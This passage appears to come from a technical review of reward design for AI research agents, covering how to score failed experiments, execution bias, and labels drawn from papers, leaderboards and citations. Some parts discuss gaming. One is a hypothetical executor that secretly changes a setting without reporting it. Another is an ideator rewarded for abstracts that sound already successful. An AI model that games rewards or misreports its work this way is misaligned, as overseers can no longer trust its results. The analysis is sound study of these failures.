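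A small penalty for each failure removes this incentive. With a penalty of *c*, A earns 0.528 − 0.6*c* and B earns 0.480 − 0.1*c*, so A stays ahead as long as *c* is below 0.096. Ning and colleagues used a penalty of a tenth of the baseline's score, which would be 0.048 here and would leave A with 0.499 and B with 0.475.

*Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* also treats a failure like a run without a gain. The ideator's reward is +1 if the score improves, 0 if it doesn't or if the program fails, and −1 if the idea is in the wrong format. This avoids the heavy penalty for failure, but gives a tiny improvement the same reward as a large one. If noise raises and lowers scores equally often, a useless idea that always runs gets an average reward of 0.5, while an idea that runs 40% of the time but always brings a large gain when it does gets only 0.4.

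**Dropping failed runs** gives A a reward of 0.60 and B 0.48, and A would still get 0.60 if its program ran only once in a hundred attempts. This rule is right for failures unrelated to the idea, such as a broken processor, but wrong for crashes the idea itself causes. If a method makes training break down in six runs out of ten, dropping those runs leaves only its four good scores.

The rule therefore depends on a reliable diagnosis, which is hard to obtain. According to *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026), automatic methods find the decisive mistake in only about a third of failed runs of multi-agent systems, even with a full record of the run.

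*ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents to repair scientific software, doesn't update the model on the text of runs that reach their time or length limit before the repair is complete, though it still counts their reward as an observation. Penalizing these runs would let the agent raise its reward by working for less time, without repairing anything better. A designer could treat ideas whose repair budget ran out the same way. They would count in the execution rate without making similar proposals less likely, but the ideator would learn nothing from them about feasibility.

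**Retries** help A only if a new attempt has a fresh chance of working. If A fails because the executor cannot install a package, the fourth attempt will fail too. Difficult ideas also need more attempts. With a limit of four, A needs 2.2 on average and B needs 1.1. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), a system that repairs or redirects failed experiments, argues that recoverable failures let an agent pursue riskier hypotheses. That is plausible, since retries moved A ahead of B in the example, but the reward must give credit for a high score as well as allow retries.

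**The mean of several implementations** leaves the expected rewards of A and B at 0.240 and 0.432 if failures still count as zero. Averaging reduces noise but doesn't correct a badly chosen value for failure. **The best of four implementations** gives 0.522 and 0.480, the same as four attempts, because every working program in the example gets the same score. Real scores are noisy, which makes the best of several too high. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, a useless idea that always runs will average 0.511 under this rule. A designer who wants to encourage rare large gains can still retest the best program and base the reward on the new score.

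**A separate feasibility score** keeps the two quantities separate, but a training algorithm usually needs a single number. Suppose the reward is the gain of working programs plus *w* times the execution rate. A earns 0.12 + 0.4*w* and B earns 0.9*w*, so B leads once *w* is above 0.24. The designer has to choose *w*, which scoring failures as zero would set by accident.

A model can also judge feasibility from the text of an idea. *TIGER* (2026) trains a model to propose ideas that suit a particular researcher. It combines a score for the researcher's taste with penalties from a fixed judge that considers feasibility among other qualities. To stop persuasive wording from raising the taste score, another model first rewrites each idea in neutral language. The same rewriting could help when scoring feasibility, since a confidently worded plan may look easier to carry out than it is.

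**Subtracting the executor's average** doesn't change the average direction of learning if there is only one executor, because GRPO already subtracts the group's average. With several executors, it stops an idea from earning more just because a strong executor received it. In the earlier example, the weak coder's average gain over both ideas is 0.6 points and the strong coder's is 2.3. Subtracting these averages removes the difference in general skill but not the interaction between coder and idea, so the idea worth 1 point earns +0.2 with the weak coder and −1.3 with the strong one.

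It is more useful to subtract the executor's score without a real idea. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* measured this on 22 data-science competitions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 69.7 alone and 80.1 when a second copy supplied ideas. It scored 75.0 when those ideas were always replaced with the sentence "Keep improving the performance of your solution". About half of the ideas' apparent benefit therefore required no specific idea. An ideator whose reward includes this half gets credit for prompting the executor to continue.

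**Shrinking** moves a score towards the overall mean, and moves it further when the score is less reliable. Suppose the mean is 0.45. One idea scored 0.60 in a single run with a reliability of 0.44, and another averaged 0.56 over four programs with a reliability of 0.76. Their rewards become 0.516 and 0.534, so the better-tested idea now ranks higher. If all ideas have the same reliability, shrinking only rescales the rewards, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes it. Shrinking also doesn't correct execution bias. If the designer shrinks each score towards the average for its kind of idea, a bias against complex ideas becomes part of every new complex idea's reward.

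A sensible starting point combines several of these rules. The designer rewards the gain over the baseline, gives every idea the same small number of attempts, and sets the penalty for a final failure roughly equal to the loss it causes. If the computing service fails, the designer reruns the attempt. Promising ideas and a random sample of the rest are then implemented afresh several times, and the average of the new scores replaces the first score. The random sample shows how often the first score was too low.

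### Should the ideator learn what is feasible?

One might object that a reward of zero for failed execution teaches the ideator something valuable, since researchers with good judgment don't propose experiments their laboratory cannot run. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), *The Ideation–Execution Gap* observed that ideas must meet a higher standard of feasibility to be executed than to be proposed. Without any penalty for failure, an ideator might fill the queue with impressive plans that never produce a result.

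Feasibility should count, as the objection says, and it already does when a failed run is given the baseline's score. The expected gain is then the execution rate multiplied by the gain of a working program. Suppose idea C also scores 0.60 when it works, but runs 90% of the time. Its expected gain is 0.108, compared with 0.048 for A, so the ideator learns to prefer the version that is easier to implement. B has a high execution rate but no expected gain, because its working programs don't improve on the baseline.

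Scoring a failed run as zero trains the ideator to be too cautious, because the penalty is as large as if the team had lost its old method as well as the time and compute. A penalty that large is correct if failures really do cause such losses, for example because the executor changes a system that people are using. In an isolated experiment, a failed run usually uses up only compute, model calls and a place in the queue.

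The ideator also learns which ideas are feasible for one particular executor. A designer who expects to change executors should therefore give the ideator a description of the current one, including its time limit and available packages. The ideator could then learn how feasibility depends on those conditions, if they vary during training.

### An agent that became cautious without a reward

Caution can develop even when nobody trains the ideator on its results. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave one agent about ten weeks to improve an unusual design for an image classifier. It ran roughly 100 experiments, one after another, and used about 2,400 processor-hours. The agent logged every result and read the log before its next proposal. It kept each change that beat the best design so far and reverted the rest.

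After a bold idea failed, the agent proposed only small changes several times in a row, although the rules allowed another bold attempt. It didn't return to bold ideas until the researchers prompted it. During a later series of unsuccessful changes, it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation of the same design.

The agent's own record gave it a reason to be bold. On the first image data set, its first accepted change added a missing component to each block of the network and produced 21.4 of the 26.9 percentage points gained in total. In the last phase, on a much larger data set, only two of 18 proposals succeeded.

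Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the preference for small steps to the rule of keeping only immediate improvements, which prevents an agent from returning to an earlier design or combining two changes that each fail alone. The agent also retreated after bold attempts failed, and they attribute this to the agent itself because the rules did not require it. They base these explanations on their reading of a single run with one agent and one problem, and call them a hypothesis. Still, the case suggests that a better reward may not be enough if the ideator can also see a list of its failures.

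They propose requiring every *k*-th experiment to use a mechanism the agent hasn't tried before, whatever its estimated chance of success. In a training loop with 128 proposals per round, a designer could reserve 13 for such ideas and allow four attempts at each. If these ideas ran as often as A, about 11 would return a score. The designer should compare their rewards with each other, not with those of the safe ideas, or the training algorithm will again make the untried ideas less likely. None of the experiments described here tested this arrangement.

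### When the executor improves

A reward becomes *stale* when a better executor replaces the one that produced it. Suppose the new executor raises the execution rate from 40% to 80% for A and from 90% to 99% for B. If failures score zero and each idea gets one attempt, A's expected reward doubles to 0.480 and B's rises to 0.475. A now ranks above B, so an ideator trained on the old rewards wrongly learns to prefer B. If failures instead receive the baseline's score, A's reward rises from 0.528 to 0.576 and B's stays at 0.480. The old rewards then understate A's lead but still rank A first.

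Training on stored results avoids the need for new experiments. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Scientist World*, turned 1,000 research papers into tasks in which an agent tries to beat the published method. They trained an ideator, the small model Qwen3-8B, in two stages. It first imitated 1,000 examples of ideas and their reasoning from earlier runs. It then learned from 1,500 already scored ideas, each rewarded relative to other ideas for the same task.

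To test the ideator, Lu and colleagues had one fixed model, GPT 5.6 Sol, implement the ideator's ideas for ten papers that were not in the training data, with instructions to follow each idea exactly. On their scale, 0 matches the published method and 100 is the typical size of the difference between a frontier model and that method. The median idea scored 41 before training, 84 after imitation and 106 after the reward stage.

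The executor was the same throughout, so its general skill cannot explain the increase. The result also shows that stored scores can be useful with a different ideator. But two-thirds of the median gain came from imitation, and with only ten papers, the extra 22 points from the rewards are uncertain. The test doesn't show how much better fresh rewards would have been.

After an idea is scored, the ideator may shift to other kinds of ideas, or the executor may improve. A standard correction called importance sampling accounts for changes in the ideator. It weights each stored idea based on how much more or less likely the current ideator is to propose it than the earlier one was. *ScienceIDE* uses a version of this correction because its model may change between the start of a run and the update. Importance sampling doesn't correct for changes in the executor, because it adjusts the weight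 of an old reward but not the reward itself.

A designer can make old rewards easier to correct after the executor changes by storing the executor's version, the specification, the program and the reason for any failure with each reward. A new executor should first rerun a random sample of old failures, because those rewards can change most. A smaller sample of old successes shows whether it also writes better programs for ideas that already ran. If half of A's old failures now work, its execution rate becomes 70%, and the designer can correct the rewards of similar ideas without rerunning them all. If the new executor tunes the baseline better, the designer needs to measure the baseline again too.

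If the ideator has stopped proposing ideas like A, new experiments still won't test them. The designer can restart training from an earlier version of the ideator, or add old ideas like A to the new experiments.

### Training the ideator and the executor together

A designer may also want to train the executor, since a better executor would make more ideas feasible. But if both models learn from the final score, each can push the other toward simple ideas. The ideator proposes B more often because B runs reliably, so the executor gets more practice with B. The execution rate for B rises from 90% to 99% while the rate for A stays at 40%, which further weakens the ideator's incentive to propose A.

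A shared score also doesn't show which model earned the reward. Suppose the ideator proposes a useless change, and the executor adjusts the learning rate without reporting it and reaches a score of 0.55. Both models earn a high reward, so the ideator learns to repeat the useless change and the executor learns that it doesn't have to follow the idea.

Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe-Code*, trained two such roles separately for programming problems. A planner describes an algorithm in words, and a coder turns the description into a program. Their method has two stages:

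1. The coder stays frozen. It writes several programs for each plan, and the planner's reward depends on how many tests those programs pass, averaged over the programs, and on how fast the algorithm is.
2. The planner stays fixed after its training. The coder writes several programs from each plan and earns a reward for passing tests and, once a program passes them all, for using little memory.

Dou and colleagues compare the coder's success rate with and without a plan. Plans helped more as the first stage went on, for all three models they tracked. The coder didn't change in that stage, so the planner must have learned to write plans that this coder could use better. The researchers chose fresh executions over a stored collection of plans partly because old plans may not match how the current planner and coder work together.

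The separation is incomplete because the coder's reward doesn't check whether the program follows the plan. The coder could ignore a bad plan, solve the problem its own way and still earn the full reward. This does little harm in a programming contest, where the aim is a correct program, but in research the score would no longer measure the quality of the idea. An executor that trains alongside an ideator should therefore be rewarded for writing a program that runs and follows the idea, and never for how well the idea scores. Ideas known to make results worse are good training examples, because a faithful program for one of them should score badly.

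Rewarding the ideator and the executor separately requires a way to locate the fault in a failed run. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (2026) sorts programs into those that don't compile, those that break a stated constraint, those that run but fail tests, and those that pass. For programs that run but fail tests, it finds the first point where the program's behaviour differs from that of a correct reference program. An executor's designer can use the first two categories directly, but the comparison is rarely possible for a new research idea because nobody has a correct program for it yet.

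*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* describes another method, in which a model learns a separate reward for each component of a system by rerunning the components that come after it. For research, this would mean implementing the same idea several times and averaging the results. This method doesn't require judging what caused a failure, but each estimate requires several executions.

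The executor's reward also needs to handle repairs carefully. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examined agents that can retry a failed tool call. When a run ends with a wrong answer, ordinary training lowers the probability of every action in it, including retries that worked. If an executor fixed four bugs and failed on the fifth, training would discourage each of the four repairs. A small reward for each new check that the program passes would avoid this, as long as the executor cannot create bugs just to fix them.

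Some systems use one model for both roles. In the coding version of *CompassPlay* (2026), a single model invents tasks and solves them, learning both roles together. Its theorem-proving version uses separate copies. Separate copies are safer for training research judgment, because the designer can freeze one while measuring a change in the other. With shared weights, an update that improves the coding also changes the ideas, and the designer cannot tell which of the two raised the score.

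The simplest arrangement is to train in turns and keep at least one executor out of training for testing. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* reports an encouraging test of this kind with executors of very different strength. Its trained ideator raised the average score on 51 new competitions from 53.2 to 58.4 with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the executor, and from 25.2 to 29.8 with the much weaker Qwen3-8B. These averages leave out failed runs unless all three runs on a competition failed, so they may not reflect a change in how often the ideas worked.

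## Using published results and judgments of the idea alone

Training an ideator on new experiments takes thousands of runs, but researchers have already published far more results than a designer could pay to produce. A designer can take labels from these publications, such as which of two methods scored higher or which of two papers had more citations. These labels depend partly on how well the original researchers carried out their work. The designer can instead reward a proposal based on its text alone, which keeps execution out of the reward but also removes any evidence that the idea works.

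### Winners taken from papers

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a model to predict which of two machine-learning ideas performs better. They built their examples from conference papers:

1. A language model reads a paper's result tables and extracts the research goal, the methods and their scores.
2. It summarises each method without the results. For a baseline, it uses the paper that introduced the method, because later papers often describe baselines briefly and sometimes unfairly.
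3. It pairs two methods only if the same paper reports both, since different papers may use different hyperparameters or prepare the data differently.
4. The method that scores higher on more benchmarks is the winner. The researchers discard ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair includes an idea published after June 2024, when the training data for GPT-4.1, the underlying model, ended. Students checked the test pairs against the papers in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. They also removed some obviously unfair comparisons, but they could not see how much tuning each method had received.

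After fine-tuning, and with a tool that searches earlier papers, GPT-4.1 predicted 77.0% of the test pairs correctly, up from about 51%. On a subset of 45 pairs about language processing, it was right on 29 (64.4%), while a majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%). With so few pairs, the size of the model's lead is uncertain.

### The authors' effort is part of the label

Comparing methods within one paper keeps the data and metrics the same, but not the effort spent on each method. Authors often tune their own method for months and run the baseline once, as the re-tuning studies found. In the invented example at the start, the new activation function would be labeled as better, although its whole advantage came from tuning.

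Failed projects are also missing from published results. Suppose researchers test 100 new ideas, of which 20 really beat their baselines and another 10 only appear to because they were tuned more. The researchers publish these 30 and abandon the rest. Every published pair then labels the new idea as the winner, and a third of those labels are wrong. A predictor that always chooses the new idea matches all 30 labels but is right about only 20 of the original 100 ideas. An ideator's untested proposals resemble the original 100 much more than the published 30.

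Even the descriptions contain some hindsight. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* points out that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project started with, because researchers revise it as results come in. A summary that leaves out every score may still include a choice the researchers made after three alternatives had failed. The predictor can learn to recognise these tested details, which a new proposal doesn't have.

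Comparisons between two older methods are less affected, because the authors have little reason to prefer either. But they may have run both with default settings, which favours methods that need little tuning. Studies that tune every method equally provide better labels, but few such studies exist.

### Recognising good ideas or the authors' ideas

A predictor could score well by working out which method is the authors' own. Suppose 60 of every 100 test pairs include the authors' method, and it wins 54 of them. To reach 77% overall, a predictor that always chooses that method needs to get only 23 of the other 40 pairs right, which is barely better than guessing.

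Wen, Si and colleagues tested for several such shortcuts. They found little difference in accuracy between pairs that the newer idea won and pairs that the older idea won. This is good evidence against the crudest shortcut, because a paper's own method is usually the newer one. If the newer method won half of the 40 remaining pairs in the example, the predictor would be right on about 89% of the pairs won by newer ideas and 44% of those won by older ones.

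They also found that the predictor had a slight bias toward longer descriptions, but it remained accurate when they added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. They then used a language model to generate other features that the predictor might be relying on, 289 of which were usable. On average, accuracy was 81.3% when the winning idea showed the feature more strongly and 68.5% when it didn't.

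Accuracy was 81.6% when the winner focused more on new conceptual frameworks and mechanisms, and 61.2% otherwise, one of the larger gaps. Authors' own methods probably have this focus more often than baselines do, but it may also go with better performance. The test cannot separate these explanations because it always treats the published winner as correct. A predictor that anticipates the result counts as accurate even if unequal tuning decided the comparison.

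Two further measurements would help show whether the predictor is simply choosing the authors' own method. One is its accuracy on pairs of older methods, where it cannot use this shortcut. The other is how often a separate model can pick out the authors' method from the two summaries. If that model does no better than chance, the predictor probably isn't using the shortcut either. Wen, Si and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the predictor relies on irrelevant features.

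They also tested the predictor on 33 unpublished pairs from the ideation-execution study, each comparing a new idea with its baseline. Nobody had filtered out the failures, and the people who ran the experiments had not invented the ideas. These experimenters still had some reason to want the new method to win, since Si and colleagues allowed them to develop the projects into their own papers. The predictor was right on 21 pairs, or 63.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 78%. Always choosing the baseline, or always choosing the new idea, would do equally well if that side won 21 of the pairs, so the trial is weak evidence that the predictor can judge new ideas.

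### Winners taken from leaderboards

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) takes its labels from Papers with Code, a website that collected published benchmark scores. For each of its 11,488 pairs of ideas, the task is to predict the winner on one particular benchmark instead of the winner by majority vote over several. But the two scores often come from different papers, so the methods may also differ in model size, training data and compute.

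A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, its accuracy fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's on those pairs. Random guessing would score 25%, because the model had to choose the right idea in both orders. Some of the drop may be due to closer scores within pairs in the second set, where the researchers did not require a minimum gap. Still, much of what the model learned may apply only to language-processing leaderboards.

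Nearly all the trained versions favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One version sometimes gave "more recent" as a reason for its choice, although the descriptions contained no dates. Mule and colleagues argue that recent ideas are often stronger, which is true of leaderboard entries. But recent entries can also benefit from larger models and more data, and an ideator shouldn't get credit for those.

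The same version was right on 67.5% of the test pairs that Wen, Si and colleagues built, so what it learned carries over to pairs labelled in a different way. Part of what carries over could be a preference for new methods, since both sets of labels come from papers whose authors wanted the new method to win.

### Citations and review scores

Citation counts can be used to compare ideas that no benchmark can compare. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge on 720,341 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The researchers matched the papers by subfield and approximate publication date, because older papers and papers in large fields collect more citations. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count. The most accurate version of the judge was right on 82.7% of 1,000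 test pairs with wider citation gaps.

To check whether the judge was relying on reputation, they assembled 541 test pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer-science professor and came from the same subfield and the same three months. Another 245 pairs matched papers more closely by topic. Training improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these two sets, so reputation and topic cannot explain everything the judge learned.

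However, the researchers used these stricter controls only for testing, so the judge could still learn from the training pairs to prefer the kind of work that well-known groups publish. They also didn't match papers on the quality of the experiments, writing or released code. The same professor's group can carry out one idea carefully and another badly, and the careful paper will probably be cited more.

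The judge also reads each paper's title and abstract, and abstracts usually report results. If extra tuning turns a gain of 1 point into a gain of 5, the judge can use the larger number to predict more citations. An untested proposal has no such result, so an ideator rewarded by this judge may learn to write abstracts that sound as if the idea has already worked.

Peer-review scores have the same problem, because reviewers assess the finished paper. Tong and colleagues found that their citation judge also identified the higher-rated of two conference submissions 88.5% of the time. These pairs were easy, with ratings that differed by a median of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that reviewers agreed on 66.0% and 71.9% of rankings of complete papers at two conferences, compared with 56.1% for ideas alone. Reviewers may agree more about papers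 partly because they can see the quality of the execution.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a model to propose research ideas. For each published paper, the model proposed several follow-up ideas, and the judge compared every pair. An idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. A majority of three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's in 81.5% of cases. With a judge that had no citation training, the figure was still 73.0%, so most of the improvement over 50% did not depend on the citation labels. Nobody tested the ideas in experiments, so it is unknown whether any of the improvement would show up there.

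### Rewards for the text of a proposal

Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, rewarded proposals without using any outcomes. Their ideator receives the title of a research grant and takes up to five steps, such as searching the literature or challenging an assumption, to write a plan for several years of work. A language model then splits the proposal into separate ideas and distinguishes what each phase proposes from how it would be carried out. It gives three scores:

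- Precedence is how far the ideas depart from earlier work, averaged over the ideas.
- Relevance is how well they address the research problem, also averaged.
- Feasibility is how credible and specific the plans are. The proposal gets the score of its weakest plan, because one unworkable phase can stop the whole project.

The reward is the average of the three scores. A bug or an unlucky seed cannot affect it, since no program is run. It can also cover research that would take years to test. But none of the scores measures whether the idea works. The activation function from the opening example could be new, relevant and easy to implement, and so earn a high reward, even though its true gain is zero.

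Kargupta and colleagues evaluated the impact of proposals with a citation judge trained by Tong and colleagues. The judge compared each proposal with a reference that another model had reconstructed from the funded project's summary, reported outcomes and likely publications. It preferred the trained model's proposals in 29.9% of cases, compared with 0.5% for an untrained model of the same size. In a small check, the judge agreed with human readers 76.7% of the time, while two human readers agreed with each other 80.0% of the time. This agreement suggests that the judge captures what readers find promising, but the readers had no experimental results either.

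Good writing can also outweigh evidence when a model judges ideas. In a blind study of 26 pairs, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* had a model compare ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of them. The model preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and giving it access to the literature did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but the model had no evidence of that.

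A designer therefore has to choose between labels from published results, which also reflect how well other people executed the idea, and scores of the idea's text, which no experiment can correct. Text scores are useful for removing duplicates and vague plans before anyone uses compute to test them. Published labels can help decide which ideas to test first. Before using either as the main reward, the designer should find out how often it disagrees with the results of fair experiments.

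### Re-running a sample of the labels

For published labels, the designer can proceed as follows:

1. Draw pairs at random from the labelled set, and note which ones include the authors' own method.
2. Write a specification for each idea from the description the predictor read.
3. Have the same executor write several fresh implementations of both ideas, with the same tuning budget for each idea.
4. Compare the average scores and count how often the published winner loses.

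If the authors released their code, the designer should also rerun it with equal tuning. If the winner changes, the original winner's lead probably came from tuning. If the winner changes only with new implementations, the cause is in the code, either the authors' or the new executor's.

Suppose 15% of the published labels are reversed, and nothing in the descriptions shows which ones. A perfect judge of ideas would disagree with every reversed label and score 85%. A predictor that scores 90% must agree with at least a third of the reversed labels, which suggests that it has also learned to predict execution, for example by recognising the method that the authors tuned.

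A score below 85% doesn't rule this out. Suppose a predictor agrees with 77% of the original labels on 200 pairs, and the designer then reruns the pairs and reverses 30 of the labels. The predictor's accuracy against the new results depends on what it chose in those 30 pairs.

| Reversed pairs where the predictor chose the published winner | Accuracy against the new results |
|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 92% |
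| 3 of 30 | 89% |
| 15 of 30 | 77% |
| 30 of 30 | 62% |

If the reversals are random, they act like execution noise. The predictor should then agree with about three of the 30 wrong labels, and it judges ideas better than 77% suggests. If it agrees with all 30, it is much worse at judging ideas than at predicting what papers report. Reversals that favour the authors' method act like execution bias.

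With 200 pairs, the 95% interval for a reversal rate of 15% runs from about 11% to 21%, so the highest score for a perfect judge could be anywhere from 79% to 89%. The new experiments can also pick the wrong winner. If they do so 5% of the time, a true reversal rate of 15% will look like 18.5%. Repeating some of the new comparisons with different executors helps estimate this error.

If each idea gets 20 tuning trials and then four fresh implementations run once each, a pair of ideas takes 48 runs and 200 pairs take 9,600. Relabelling a training set of 6,000 pairs the same way would take 288,000 runs. The designer will probably have to leave out ideas that need very large models, so the measured reversal rate will apply only to ideas that can be tested on smaller models.

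Text scores have no published winner to reverse, but the designer can run a similar check. The designer draws proposals at random from the top and bottom quarters of the scores, hides the scores from the executor, and compares the average gains. If the top quarter gains no more than the bottom, the designer shouldn't use the score to reward research judgment. The proposals must be small enough to test, which rules out multi-year plans like those that Kargupta and colleagues rewarded.
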